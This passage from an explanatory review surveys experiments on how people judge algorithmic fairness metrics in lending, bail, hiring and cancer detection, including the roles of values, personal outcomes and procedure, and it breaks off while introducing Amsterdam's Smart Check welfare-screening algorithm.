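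The 26 participants made 128 pairings of an attribute with a metric. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairings. It requires that an applicant's result stay the same if only one attribute, such as age, were different. Metrics that participants had defined themselves came second with 28, and equal opportunity came third with 20. Nobody chose statistical parity. Twenty participants used different metrics for different attributes. For example, one chose equal opportunity for foreign workers, but wanted equal approval rates for men and women who were alike in some relevant respect.

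Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Combining metrics does not avoid the trade-offs between them. A model that ignores sex passes the counterfactual test for sex but may still approve a smaller share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. If the lender corrects this by using a lower cut-off for women, a woman just above the new cut-off would be refused if she were a man, so the model fails the counterfactual test. The participants did not have to build a model that met their demands.

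Luo and colleagues excluded four other participants from the analysis because these participants judged fairness by the information a model used rather than by its results. No metric that compares outcomes could have been the right choice for them.

### When a gap between groups seems fair

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined whether people want equality when the groups themselves seem to differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both races:

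| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved this gap. They rated it above even the system that was 88% accurate for both races, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

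This preference is strange because the system with 88% for both races would help patients of Race B without making patients of Race A worse off. Egalitarians and people who give priority to the worst off would both choose that system. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a baseline and disliked departures from it. Participants may also have doubted whether 88% was achievable for Race B.

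The cause of the gap also seemed to matter. In some questions, the race with the more accurate model also had three or twenty times as much training data, so a shortage of data could explain the other race's lower accuracy. Participants showed no significant preference among the three systems in these questions. When the race with the less accurate model had more data, they usually rated the system that preserved the gap significantly higher. They apparently found a gap easier to accept when they attributed it to cancer being harder to detect in one group, rather than to developers collecting too little data.

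The study analysed answers from only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. Most of the others did not finish, and the rest failed quality checks. The researchers recruited through a university's computer science department, its graduate residences and online data science groups, so the results may not apply to the general public.

### Why the results vary

The experiments' results differ partly because participants had different metrics to choose from. Statistical parity did best in Srivastava and colleagues' study, where the alternatives were other ways of equalising rates between groups. In the credit study, people could also choose metrics concerned with individuals, and nobody wanted statistical parity. These results are compatible, because someone might think statistical parity is the best way to compare groups but prefer not to compare groups at all.

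The information people receive also affects which metric they prefer. The scholarship study showed participants every student's grade, which made any departure from grade order obvious. It gave no reasons for some students' lower grades, although some participants mentioned the students' social and economic circumstances as a reason to adjust the ranking. A survey that described the students' schools might have found more support for parity.

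Explaining a trade-off can also change people's minds. Starke and colleagues describe a study by Nyarko and colleagues in which people initially opposed using race or gender to predict a defendant's risk. Support rose substantially once they learned that including these attributes could lead to better outcomes for minorities. When researchers ask only whether a tool should use race, people's answers may therefore reflect their guesses about the consequences as much as their values.

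Some people may not understand the metric they are judging. The same review cites Saha and colleagues, who found that people who understood a metric's definition were more likely to reject it. Apparent support for a metric may therefore come partly from confusion. In the credit study, nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand, and ten changed how they prioritized different attributes after working with the metrics.

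The setting probably also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues found that people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high, while a study by Koene and colleagues in the same review found that people put ethical considerations above accuracy. Albach and Wright asked people which information an algorithm may fairly use in six settings, from bail to hospital resources, and the answers were mostly consistent across settings. People's views may be more stable about which information is fair to use than about metrics, which are less familiar.

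### Disagreement about facts or about values

Two people may want different metrics because their values differ, or they may share values but disagree about the facts, like the two directors who disagreed about whether the lender's records were accurate. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these explanations in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, but they surveyed people about which information an algorithm may fairly use, not which metric it should meet.

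The researchers asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. Of the 196 crowdworkers in the group, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges in a bail decision, but only 21% thought so of education and behaviour at school. They were almost evenly split on personality, with 46% calling it fair and 44% unfair.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed that people reach these judgements in two steps. They first form beliefs about the information, such as whether it is reliable or whether a person can control it, and then weigh those beliefs to decide whether its use is fair. Participants rated eight such properties on a seven-point scale. A statistical model then estimated how the odds that someone would call the information fair changed with each extra point:

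| Belief about the information | Change in the odds of "fair" per point |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to break bail | × 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| It is caused by belonging to a protected group | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
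| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Suppose one person has a 50% chance of calling the use of neighbourhood crime fair. A second person who rates it three points higher for relevance, but otherwise agrees with the first, would have a 94% chance. If the second person instead rated it three points higher as a cause of breaking bail, the chance would be 68%.

Using one set of weights for everyone's beliefs, the researchers correctly predicted about 88% of crowdworkers' judgments of whether a use of information was fair, and 87% of those in a more representative sample. If people had weighed their beliefs very differently, the same weights should have predicted many people's judgments poorly. The researchers concluded that people mostly share their moral reasoning and disagree about the properties. They hoped better data on those properties could bring people closer to agreement.

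The 88% accuracy partly reflects how widely people agree about some kinds of information. Nearly everyone approves of using current charges, for example, so many answers could be predicted without knowing anything about the individual. Based on the published figures for the crowdworkers, guessing the majority view of each kind of information would be right about 72% of the time. Knowing people's beliefs about the information cut the errors from 28% to 12%, so those beliefs do account for much of the disagreement.

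It is less clear that these are beliefs about facts. Relevance has by far the strongest effect, and whether information is "relevant for making this decision" is partly a moral question. A person may accept that school grades predict reoffending and still call them irrelevant to bail, meaning that a judge should not consider them. More data would not change their answer. People may also first decide that using some information is unfair, and then call it irrelevant for that reason.

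The overall pattern of ratings barely changed when the researchers left out the fairness question, so the question itself is unlikely to have distorted the results. This comparison does not show which judgement individuals made first, because people can have a moral view of school grades before anyone asks about it.

The results also undermine part of the researchers' explanation. Participants disagreed especially strongly about whether information was caused by belonging to a protected group and whether using it could harm such groups. But these were the two beliefs that did not significantly affect judgements of fairness, so disagreement about them cannot explain much of the disagreement about fairness.

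Even when people rated all eight properties the same, the odds of calling a use of information fair were 54% higher in the more representative sample than among the crowdworkers. This suggests that people also differ in how much they require before they call something fair, which may be a difference in values. The model did worst on mild opinions, misclassifying 36% of "slightly unfair" ratings but only 1% of the most favourable ones. The survey is therefore evidence that people disagree partly over facts, but it doesn't rule out moral disagreement.

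### Politics, experience and gender

In a later survey, reported in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 Americans whether it was fair to use eight kinds of information in bail decisions. Conservatives rated its use as fairer than liberals did. The average rating rose by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale for each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point across the whole range.

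Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the eight kinds of information in almost the same order, with the current charge and previous offences near the top and race at the bottom. They seem to disagree more about how much of this information a court may use than about which kinds are worse. This disagreement could come from different values or from different beliefs about the causes of crime. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research showing that American conservatives are more likely to explain crime by individual choices, and liberals by social conditions. They did not ask respondents about these beliefs, so their survey cannot separate the two explanations.

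People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other people did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for the other six kinds of information. Only about 48 participants had attended a hearing, and the survey did not establish whether attending had changed their views.

In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) found that men and women differed in their views on fairness. Among 163 people who answered through social media and email lists, women were more supportive than men of eliminating racial disparities in a criminal risk tool even if this made it less accurate (an average of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Women were also more opposed to letting a course recommendation program use students' gender if this improved accuracy but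 steered women away from science. The difference over course recommendations also appeared in a sample of 573 people from Google's survey service and among computer science students.

### What a lecture and discussion changed

If people disagree because they have not thought about the subject, teaching them about it might reduce their disagreement. Pierson tested this with 87 students in two computer science classes. The students read ProPublica's article on COMPAS and took a survey. Pierson then gave an hour-long lecture that covered the conflict between fairness metrics, with time for questions and discussion, and the students took the survey again.

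Afterwards, 92% of the students said that at least one of their opinions had changed, though mostly only slightly. They became more supportive of using algorithms instead of judges, and more opposed to letting companies keep their algorithms secret. They changed their minds less about whether COMPAS was unfair. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.3 to 5.2 among men and from 5.5 to 4.9 among women, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

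The students also did not consistently move closer together. Their answers became more varied about the course recommendations and slightly more varied about COMPAS. Pierson suggests that the students had come to appreciate how complex the subject is. They had also read only ProPublica's side before the first survey, which may explain some of their initial agreement, and learning the other side could then have divided them.

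The experiment had no comparison group, and an hour of teaching is a weak test of what discussion can achieve. Students also heard in the lecture that almost all academics support transparency, which may explain why they moved towards it. Still, the results fit Rawls's view that careful people can understand one another's reasons and continue to disagree.

### Practitioners and the public

People who work on AI usually choose a provider's metric, and their priorities may differ from those of the people their systems judge. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners, 755 crowdworkers and a representative sample of 743 Americans about values such as fairness, privacy and safety. Practitioners considered these values less important overall than the representative sample did, and emphasised different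 ones. The survey covered broad values, so it does not show that the two groups would choose different metrics.

The credit study comes closer to showing this. Luo and colleagues report that experts working with the same German data often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status. The study's participants checked six attributes on average, including whether an applicant had given a telephone number. Experts also commonly use statistical parity, which no participant chose, and accept gaps of around 10%. Participants would accept an average gap of only 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign workers and other applicants.

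However, the study compared its participants with published accounts of what experts do, instead of giving experts the same task. Practitioners often choose a metric because it is easy to calculate or because a legal rule refers to it. They might choose differently if they were free to follow their own values, and the participants might accept larger gaps if they had to build the system.

Technical training may not be the main cause of the difference. Pierson found no significant difference between the views of computer scientists and those of people from other academic backgrounds, although the samples were too small to rule one out. Men and women gave different answers, and most computer scientists are men, so the profession's gender balance could explain part of any gap between practitioners and the public.

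### What a majority preference can show

Suppose a large, careful survey found that 60% of people favoured equal opportunity for loans. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises research that treats such judgements as a "ground truth" for testing metrics, because this assumes that people are good judges of what is fair.

A majority view can still count as evidence under some conditions. Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If 101 such people each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has only a 45% chance, it will be wrong just as often. Surveys on metrics give little reason to assume that Condorcet's conditions hold, because many participants may misunderstand a metric in the same way or be misled by the same prejudice.

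Moral philosophers also rely on people's judgements about cases. Hedden's argument about the coins and rooms depends on readers agreeing that the predictor treats everyone fairly. If most people who understood the example disagreed, that would be a reason to re-examine the argument. The quality of a judgement matters as well as the number of people who share it, so a considered view from someone who knows the trade-offs should carry more weight than a quick rating of an unfamiliar table.

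Majority preferences can also hide the views of the people most affected. Although the researchers sought out participants with experience of the legal system, only 15% of those in the second bail survey had attended a bail hearing, and the other 85% could easily outvote them on juvenile records. Majorities in different surveys may also support incompatible metrics. If most people in one survey wanted equal false positive rates and most in another wanted predictive parity, neither result would establish which metric should take priority.

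Surveys are more useful for predicting where people will disagree with a provider than for deciding which metric is right. A university that reorders scholarship applicants to achieve statistical parity should expect objections from people who think grades should decide, even if parity is the right standard. A lender that checks for unfairness only by age and sex should expect some applicants to ask why it considers whether they have a telephone.

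## How a difference in values becomes a judgement of unfairness

People can disagree with a provider's fairness metric without thinking its system is unfair. They may also judge a system unfair when they don't know it has a metric. Disagreement about values leads to a judgement of unfairness only through several steps, and researchers have tested some of these much better than others.

### The proposed chain

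Suppose our lender refuses an applicant in group B who would have repaid. She learns that the lender approves half of group A but only a fifth of group B. She compares this with her own standard, that both groups should have the same approval rate. She then looks for a reason for the difference. She may think that the lender made a mistake, or that it cares about profit and not about people like her. She then accepts the refusal, contests it or goes to another lender. If she blames the lender's motives, she may also stop seeing it as legitimate and decide that it should not have the power to refuse people credit.

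Lindermayr and colleagues propose a framework that includes most of these steps. People compare their understanding of the system with a set of norms, then judge both the particular decision and the system as a whole. Trust in the provider and other people's opinions also affect this judgement. Someone who has already accepted a system may also come to think it fairer as a result. Some people weigh the information they have, while others rely on superficial cues. For example, an applicant might judge a lender by a curt refusal letter and never consider its approval rates.

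According to fairness theory, one of several accounts of how employees judge fairness that Cropanzano et al. (2001) review, people blame a decision-maker if they can imagine a better outcome, think the decision-maker could have brought it about, and think the decision-maker should have. People's values mostly affect the third judgement, while the impossibility theorems are relevant to the second. When base rates are unequal, the lender could not have met every metric, but it could have met the one this applicant cares about, so citing the theorems is unlikely to satisfy her.

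| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| She learns of the decision or rule | Experiments supply the information, so they reveal little about what people notice for themselves |
| She compares it with her own standard | People with different values do judge the same system differently in experiments |
| She explains the gap by error or motive | Mostly indirect evidence |
| She accepts, contests or leaves | Many studies ask only about intentions, and people's behaviour does not always follow their judgements |

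Nobody appears to have followed the same people through all four steps.

### Choosing a metric and judging an allocation

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) studied the second step in an experiment with 109 participants at a laboratory in Zurich, all with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The participants read about a fictional American employment agency that used an algorithm to predict which unemployed people would find a job after coaching, and offered coaching to those people. They all saw the same set of results, which covered white and Black job seekers. They rated the fairness of the allocation, chose one of four metrics for judging it, calculated that metric for each race, and then rated the allocation again.

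The four metrics were equal accuracy, equal opportunity, statistical parity and the "true-positives comparison". The last compares the share of all job seekers in each group who receive coaching and then find a job. The equivalent for lending is the share of all applicants who get a loan and repay it.

| Metric chosen | People | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
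| Equal accuracy | 25 | 77% | 72% | 4.2 |
| Equal opportunity | 48 | 78% | 69% | 3.4 |
| Statistical parity | 22 | 88% | 67% | 3.0 |
| True-positives comparison | 14 | 69% | 46% | 2.5 |

The paper gives the rating scale as 1 to 7 in one place and 1 to 5 in another. It must be 1 to 7, because the average final rating for fairness to white job seekers was 5.27. On that scale, even the people who chose equal accuracy were close to neutral about the allocation.

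The equal-opportunity figures are also mistaken. The printed 78% and 69% are the shares of coached people who found a job, which are the figures for predictive parity. The other figures imply that the agency coached about 95% of white and 87% of Black job seekers who could benefit. The gap is about the same size either way, so the mistake matters little here.

In the experiment, participants who chose different fairness metrics judged the same allocation differently. Their values may not explain this difference, because participants chose their own metrics and those who chose equal accuracy may have been more comfortable with the allocation from the start. The researchers' regression controls for age and gender but not for each person's first rating.

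Each metric also came with its own gap between the races. People who chose equal accuracy calculated a gap of 5 percentage points, while those who chose the true-positives comparison calculated one of 23. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the ratings depended on the size of the gap and not on the choice of metric. In their regression, a gap 10 percentage points larger goes with a rating about 0.6 points lower. However, each metric has only one gap in this experiment, so no statistical method can fully separate the two effects. The regression separates them only because it apparently treats the four metrics as a single numeric variable. A better test would show people who favour the same metric several allocations with different gaps.

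Even if the gap is what matters, values could still play a part, because a person's metric determines which gap she looks at. All the participants saw the same table of results, but the gaps they found ranged from 5 to 23 points.

The experiment also tested whether guidance changes people's choices. About half of the participants picked a metric directly. The others answered two questions based on the utility-based framework, about who benefits from coaching and whether people who would not find a job deserve it equally, and their answers determined their metric. The published counts imply these choices:

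| Metric | Without guidance (54 people) | With guidance (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 |
| True-positives comparison | 4 | 10 |

The researchers emphasise that more people chose the true-positives comparison, which they thought fitted the scenario best, but the rise from 4 people to 10 could easily be chance. The counts give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96, whereas the paper reports 3.28. The fall in equal accuracy and the rise in equal opportunity are clearer, though the format of the questions may explain them. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so people answering at random would have reached it half the time. The guided choices did not differ significantly from what random answers would produce.

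Guidance had no detectable effect on the final ratings, but metrics may still matter to perceived fairness. Even if people's ratings depended entirely on their metric, the change in choices would have lowered the guided group's average by only about 0.2 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

### Systems that favour disadvantaged groups

A study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, gives stronger evidence because it used random assignment. Each of 1,193 Americans read one randomly chosen description of an algorithm that advises companies on whom to interview or courts on whom to release on bail. Among otherwise similar people, an "affirmative" algorithm favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination, a "discriminatory" one favoured historically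 privileged groups, and a "fair" one treated everyone alike. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

Support for the fair system did not depend on politics, and participants generally condemned the discriminatory one. They disagreed about the affirmative system. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. Liberals rated it about as positively as the fair system, and conservatives rated it about as negatively as the discriminatory one. In the bail study, liberals also viewed it more favorably, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings there differed by race instead, with white participants rating the affirmative system less fair than other participants did.

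The chain predicts this result, since people with different values read the same description and judged it differently. But the differences were modest. For fairness ratings in hiring, a standard measure of effect size was 0.19 for the type of system and only 0.02 for how much that effect depended on politics. Most of what made a system seem fair or unfair influenced liberals and conservatives similarly.

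Participants may agree less about the fair system than their answers suggest. They were told that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group, which supporters of several rival metrics could have accepted. They were not told its approval rates or error rates. If they had learned that the system approved 50% of one group and 20% of another, some might have stopped calling it fair.

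Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. About 82% of participants named racial minorities as marginalised, but only 23% named women or men, 16% named people on low incomes and 13% named LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups. In the bail study, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. Both these beliefs and support for the affirmative system vary with politics and race. This is consistent with the explanation but does not show that the beliefs cause the support.

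The researchers also told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to marginalised groups. This had no significant effect on how people judged any of the systems. But the statement deliberately did not say which groups were marginalised, so a conservative and a liberal could both have believed it while thinking of different people. The result therefore does not show that facts cannot change such opinions.

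### Whether the outcome favours the person

Participants in both experiments judged decisions about other people. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) gave participants a personal stake. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online tasks, that a new algorithm would decide who earned a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Some workers saw an algorithm with similar error rates for every group. Others saw a biased version, with an error rate of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and similar disparities by age and race. Each worker then passed or failed, supposedly because of their record but actually at random.

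A worker's own result affected their rating of the algorithm's fairness more than twice as much as bias between groups did. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while bias lowered it by 0.40 points.

This need not be selfishness, since most of the workers had expected to pass, and someone who believes she is qualified may reasonably take a failure as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, so surprise cannot explain the whole effect.

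People may also adjust their idea of fairness to suit their own interests. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Leigh Thompson and the economist George Loewenstein had people negotiate a wage dispute on behalf of a union or an employer. Each side's idea of a fair wage was biased towards its own interest, and the further apart these ideas were, the longer the strikes lasted. Similarly, an applicant refused by the lender might come to favour whichever metric would have helped her. Her disagreement with the lender's values would then result from the refusal and would not be an independent cause of her complaint.

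Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, studied people who dealt with a system repeatedly. Participants played small business owners who could apply for a loan up to ten times and try to raise their credit score between applications. Some participants faced a lending model that treated two groups alike, while others faced one that approved members of one group at a rate 20 percentage points higher than members of the other with the same credit score. After every application, participants saw charts comparing the model's decisions about the two groups.

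They then rated the model's fairness on six statements, for a maximum of 30 points. An asterisk marks a reliable effect:

| Version of the experiment | People | Effect of bias on the average rating | Effect of bias on the disfavoured group's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a credit score is equally hard for everyone | 368 | −0.59 | −1.41* |
| Improving is easier from a low score | 328 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
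| Improving is harder from a low score | 385 | −1.45* | −2.14* |
| The groups are men and women | 416 | −0.45 | −1.38* |

Unfairness between groups reliably lowered the average fairness rating in only one of the four experiments. In three experiments it lowered the ratings given by people in the disfavoured group, but it never lowered the ratings given by people in the favoured group. When the model preferred men to women with the same credit score, men rated it about as fair as other participants rated a model that treated the sexes equally.

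If participants were applying an impartial standard, the favoured group should have objected too. Some participants may instead have used a standard unrelated to groups. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that people judged the model partly by whether it rewarded them for raising their own score. This could explain why bias mattered least when people with low scores found it easiest to improve.

### Whether the process seems fair

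A third explanation is that people care about how a decision-maker treats them. In a review of research on reactions to decisions, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) credit John Thibaut and Laurens Walker with showing in the 1970s that fair procedures affect how people react to outcomes. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, such as a chance to present evidence, from control over the decision. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also see fair treatment as a sign that an authority respects them. This would explain why a chance to speak can make a decision seem fairer even when it comes too late to change anything.

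Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested these ideas with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system:

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
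|---|---|
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants did not value an appeal, the audit or the option to ask for a human more in systems that made more mistakes. They should have if they valued these procedures only for correcting mistakes, so the result fits the view that people value them partly for their own sake. Applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work well in a system with many errors.

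The bias audit, the feature closest to a fairness metric, had the smallest effect. Job seekers did not learn what the audit measured or whether the system had passed, so this result does not prove that they care little about equality between groups.

By contrast, Wang, Harper and Zhu found that descriptions of the process made no overall difference to perceived fairness. The descriptions varied in how the organisation had built the algorithm, how much it published and whether its staff considered each decision. None of these gave workers a way to respond to a failure. Gemalmaz and Yin describe a similar result from a loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which explanations and a chance to contest the decision improved perceived fairness, but human oversight did little. People seem to value usable rights more than assurances about how the provider works.

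A provider may not win people over by announcing its fairness metric. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer, but letting the group adjust the result did.

Some complaints about process are also complaints about values. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people imaginary decisions, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account, with various styles of explanation. Participants worried about arbitrary decisions, generalisations and a loss of dignity. An applicant who thinks a lender should not judge her by other people's behaviour disagrees with the lender's values, and equalising error rates between groups would not meet her objection.

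Procedural fairness tends to matter most to people who have received a bad outcome, so the applicants whom the lender refuses will probably pay the most attention to how it treated them. Their reaction may also depend on what they expected. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* reports from five studies of employees that those who trusted their managers reacted especially badly when both the outcome and the process were poor, while those who distrusted their managers reacted especially well when both were good.

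### When a fair process does not win acceptance

Research on moral conviction suggests that people sometimes reject decisions they dislike even when the process is fair, so treating users well may not be enough to make them accept a provider's choice of metric. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of attitudes that people regard as matters of right and wrong. People experience these convictions as objectively and universally true, and are comparatively unlikely to give them up because an authority or their peers disagree.

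*Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) argues that people with a strong conviction about an outcome accept a decision mainly if they think it is the right one. In some early experiments on criminal justice, participants who read that a defendant was guilty thought his death equally fair whether it followed a trial or vigilantes killed him. A proper procedure made a difference only when his guilt was unclear.

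A conviction can also change how people see the procedure. In research on issues such as abortion and immigration, people's convictions were at first unrelated to how fair they thought the US Supreme Court's procedures were. Once the Court threatened the outcome they wanted, the strength of their convictions predicted these fairness judgements, while their earlier opinion of the Court did not. This is the nearest evidence for the last step in the chain, where disagreement with a decision becomes doubt about the institution. A survey taken after a decision therefore cannot treat complaints about the process as a separate cause, because some of them may come from dislike of the result.

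The effects can extend to behaviour. Mullen and Nadler (2008) found that people who read about a trial that ended against their moral convictions were less willing to accept the verdict and more likely to keep a pen they had borrowed.

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler re-examined this research and argued that fair treatment still affects whether people with strong convictions accept a decision. The 2008 article was a reply to them. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since a conviction could weaken the effect of a fair process without removing it.

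None of this research concerned fairness metrics, and it probably applies more to some disputes about them than to others. Participants in the credit study needed so much effort to understand metrics such as equalised odds that few people can have a moral conviction about them, but many have convictions about whether an institution may favour one race over another. A provider that consults its users might therefore win acceptance for a choice between two error rates, but not for a rule that lowers the cut-off for a disadvantaged group. Lima and colleagues did not measure how strongly participants held their views, so their study cannot test this prediction.

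### Mistake or motive

The third step, in which a person explains the gap, has the least evidence behind it. The difference between a mistake and a bad motive matters to the lender, because the lender can correct a mistake without changing its values.

The most direct evidence comes from social media. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults about the gap between the news they say they want and the news platforms infer they want from their behaviour. Participants attributed this gap to a mismatch between the platforms' incentives and their own values. But curating news differs from deciding who gets a loan, and the participants were not discussing equality between groups.

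In the Mechanical Turk experiment, bias between groups lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by about one point when an outside company had built it, but made almost no difference when the organisation's own staff had. Workers may have thought that an outside company cared less about them or was less competent. Wang, Harper and Zhu did not ask them why, so the result shows only that who built an algorithm can affect how people respond to the same bias.

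Assumptions about what other people prefer might also encourage suspicion. Among the participants in Zurich who chose a metric without guidance, about 65% expected their own choice to be the most popular. If our applicant thinks nearly everyone favours equal approval rates, she may find it hard to believe that the lender chose another metric in good faith.

Blame may also protect a person's self-image. *When Fair Procedures Don’t Work* proposes that people who feel threatened by an outcome tend to blame others for it, and may then judge the process unfair even when it was fair. On this account, the applicant attacks the lender's motives to avoid seeing herself as a bad risk. The blame would then come before the objection to the metric, the reverse of the proposed order.

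### Staying with a system that seems unfair

Continued use does not necessarily mean that users accept a system as fair. In the loan experiments, people in the disfavoured group usually thought the model less fair, but they did not apply less often or make fewer attempts to improve their credit scores. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the chance to improve led participants to put their earnings before fairness.

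But money alone does not seem to explain it. An application cost 50 coins and paid 100 if the model approved it, so applying was profitable on average only if the chance of approval was above 50%. A person in the favoured group reached a 50% chance with a credit score of 500, while a person in the disfavoured group needed 650. The disfavoured group therefore had both a financial and a moral reason to stop sooner. Perhaps they hoped to reach a higher score, or did not calculate the odds.

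In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants could leave but could not improve their qualifications, and their willingness to stay did depend on whether the system favoured their group. A real borrower's decision to leave probably also depends on whether another lender will accept her.

The job seekers' judgements of AI hiring also differed from what they intended to do. On a five-point scale, they rated its legitimacy at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted that it was legitimate but still intended to apply. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt point out that an employer therefore cannot infer from a large number of applications that people accept its system.

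### How much a difference in values explains

In the experiments with personal stakes, the person's own outcome had a larger effect than unfairness between groups. But those experiments probably understate the effect of a value mismatch. Wang, Harper and Zhu treated unequal error rates as unfair, but some of their participants may have shared Northpointe's view that other comparisons matter more. An average fall of 0.40 points could combine a large fall among people who cared about equal error rates with no change among people who did not. The researchers did not ask participants which metric they favoured, so nobody can tell from the results whether this happened.

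A direct test would first ask people which metric they prefer, and later randomly assign them to a system that meets or fails it. It would also vary whether each person gets a good outcome and whether they can appeal. This would separate the three explanations, which existing studies mostly examine one or two at a time.

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a limited role for values. A mismatch in values can make people judge the same system differently, as the hiring study shows, and it probably matters most when a rule openly favours one group or when the person judging has nothing to gain or lose. For someone whom a system has just refused, the refusal is likely to matter more. The effects of values and outcomes are also hard to separate, because a bad outcome may prompt a person to look at the metric for the first time and may influence which metric she thinks is right.

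### Resented systems and accepted ones

These studies measure perceived fairness and legitimacy, which don't show whether a provider has chosen the right metric or is entitled to decide. Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish (2023), in *Beyond Fairness*, suggest that matching a product's moral values to its users' may make them more willing to accept it. They have not tested this, and they warn that going too far to satisfy users' moral biases can cause harm. A lender whose customers were prejudiced against group B, for example, could please most of them by discriminating against that group.

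Conversely, suppose that equal opportunity is the right standard for loans and that our lender is entitled to apply it. The lender still refuses 800 of the 1,000 applicants in B, including 40 who would have repaid. Many of those refused may resent the decision, either because they wanted the money or because they favour statistical parity. Their resentment is a reason for the lender to check its reasoning and data, but it does not make the metric wrong.

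A provider can also gain approval without deserving it. The job seekers preferred systems that offered an appeal, without knowing whether appeals ever succeeded. An employer could offer appeals, reject them all, and still look more attractive than a competitor that made fewer mistakes.

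## Amsterdam's welfare screening system and the people it screened

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It was a real system, whereas most experiments on perceived fairness describe imaginary ones. The city tried hard to make it fair, choosing a fairness metric and testing the algorithm for bias. It also consulted an advisory council that included welfare claimants, and the council told the city to stop.

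The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, traces the city's Smart Check project from its start in 2019. A caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the Smart Check system to take over the first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. The city projected that the system would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

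Officials knew such a project could go badly wrong. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the city built Smart Check

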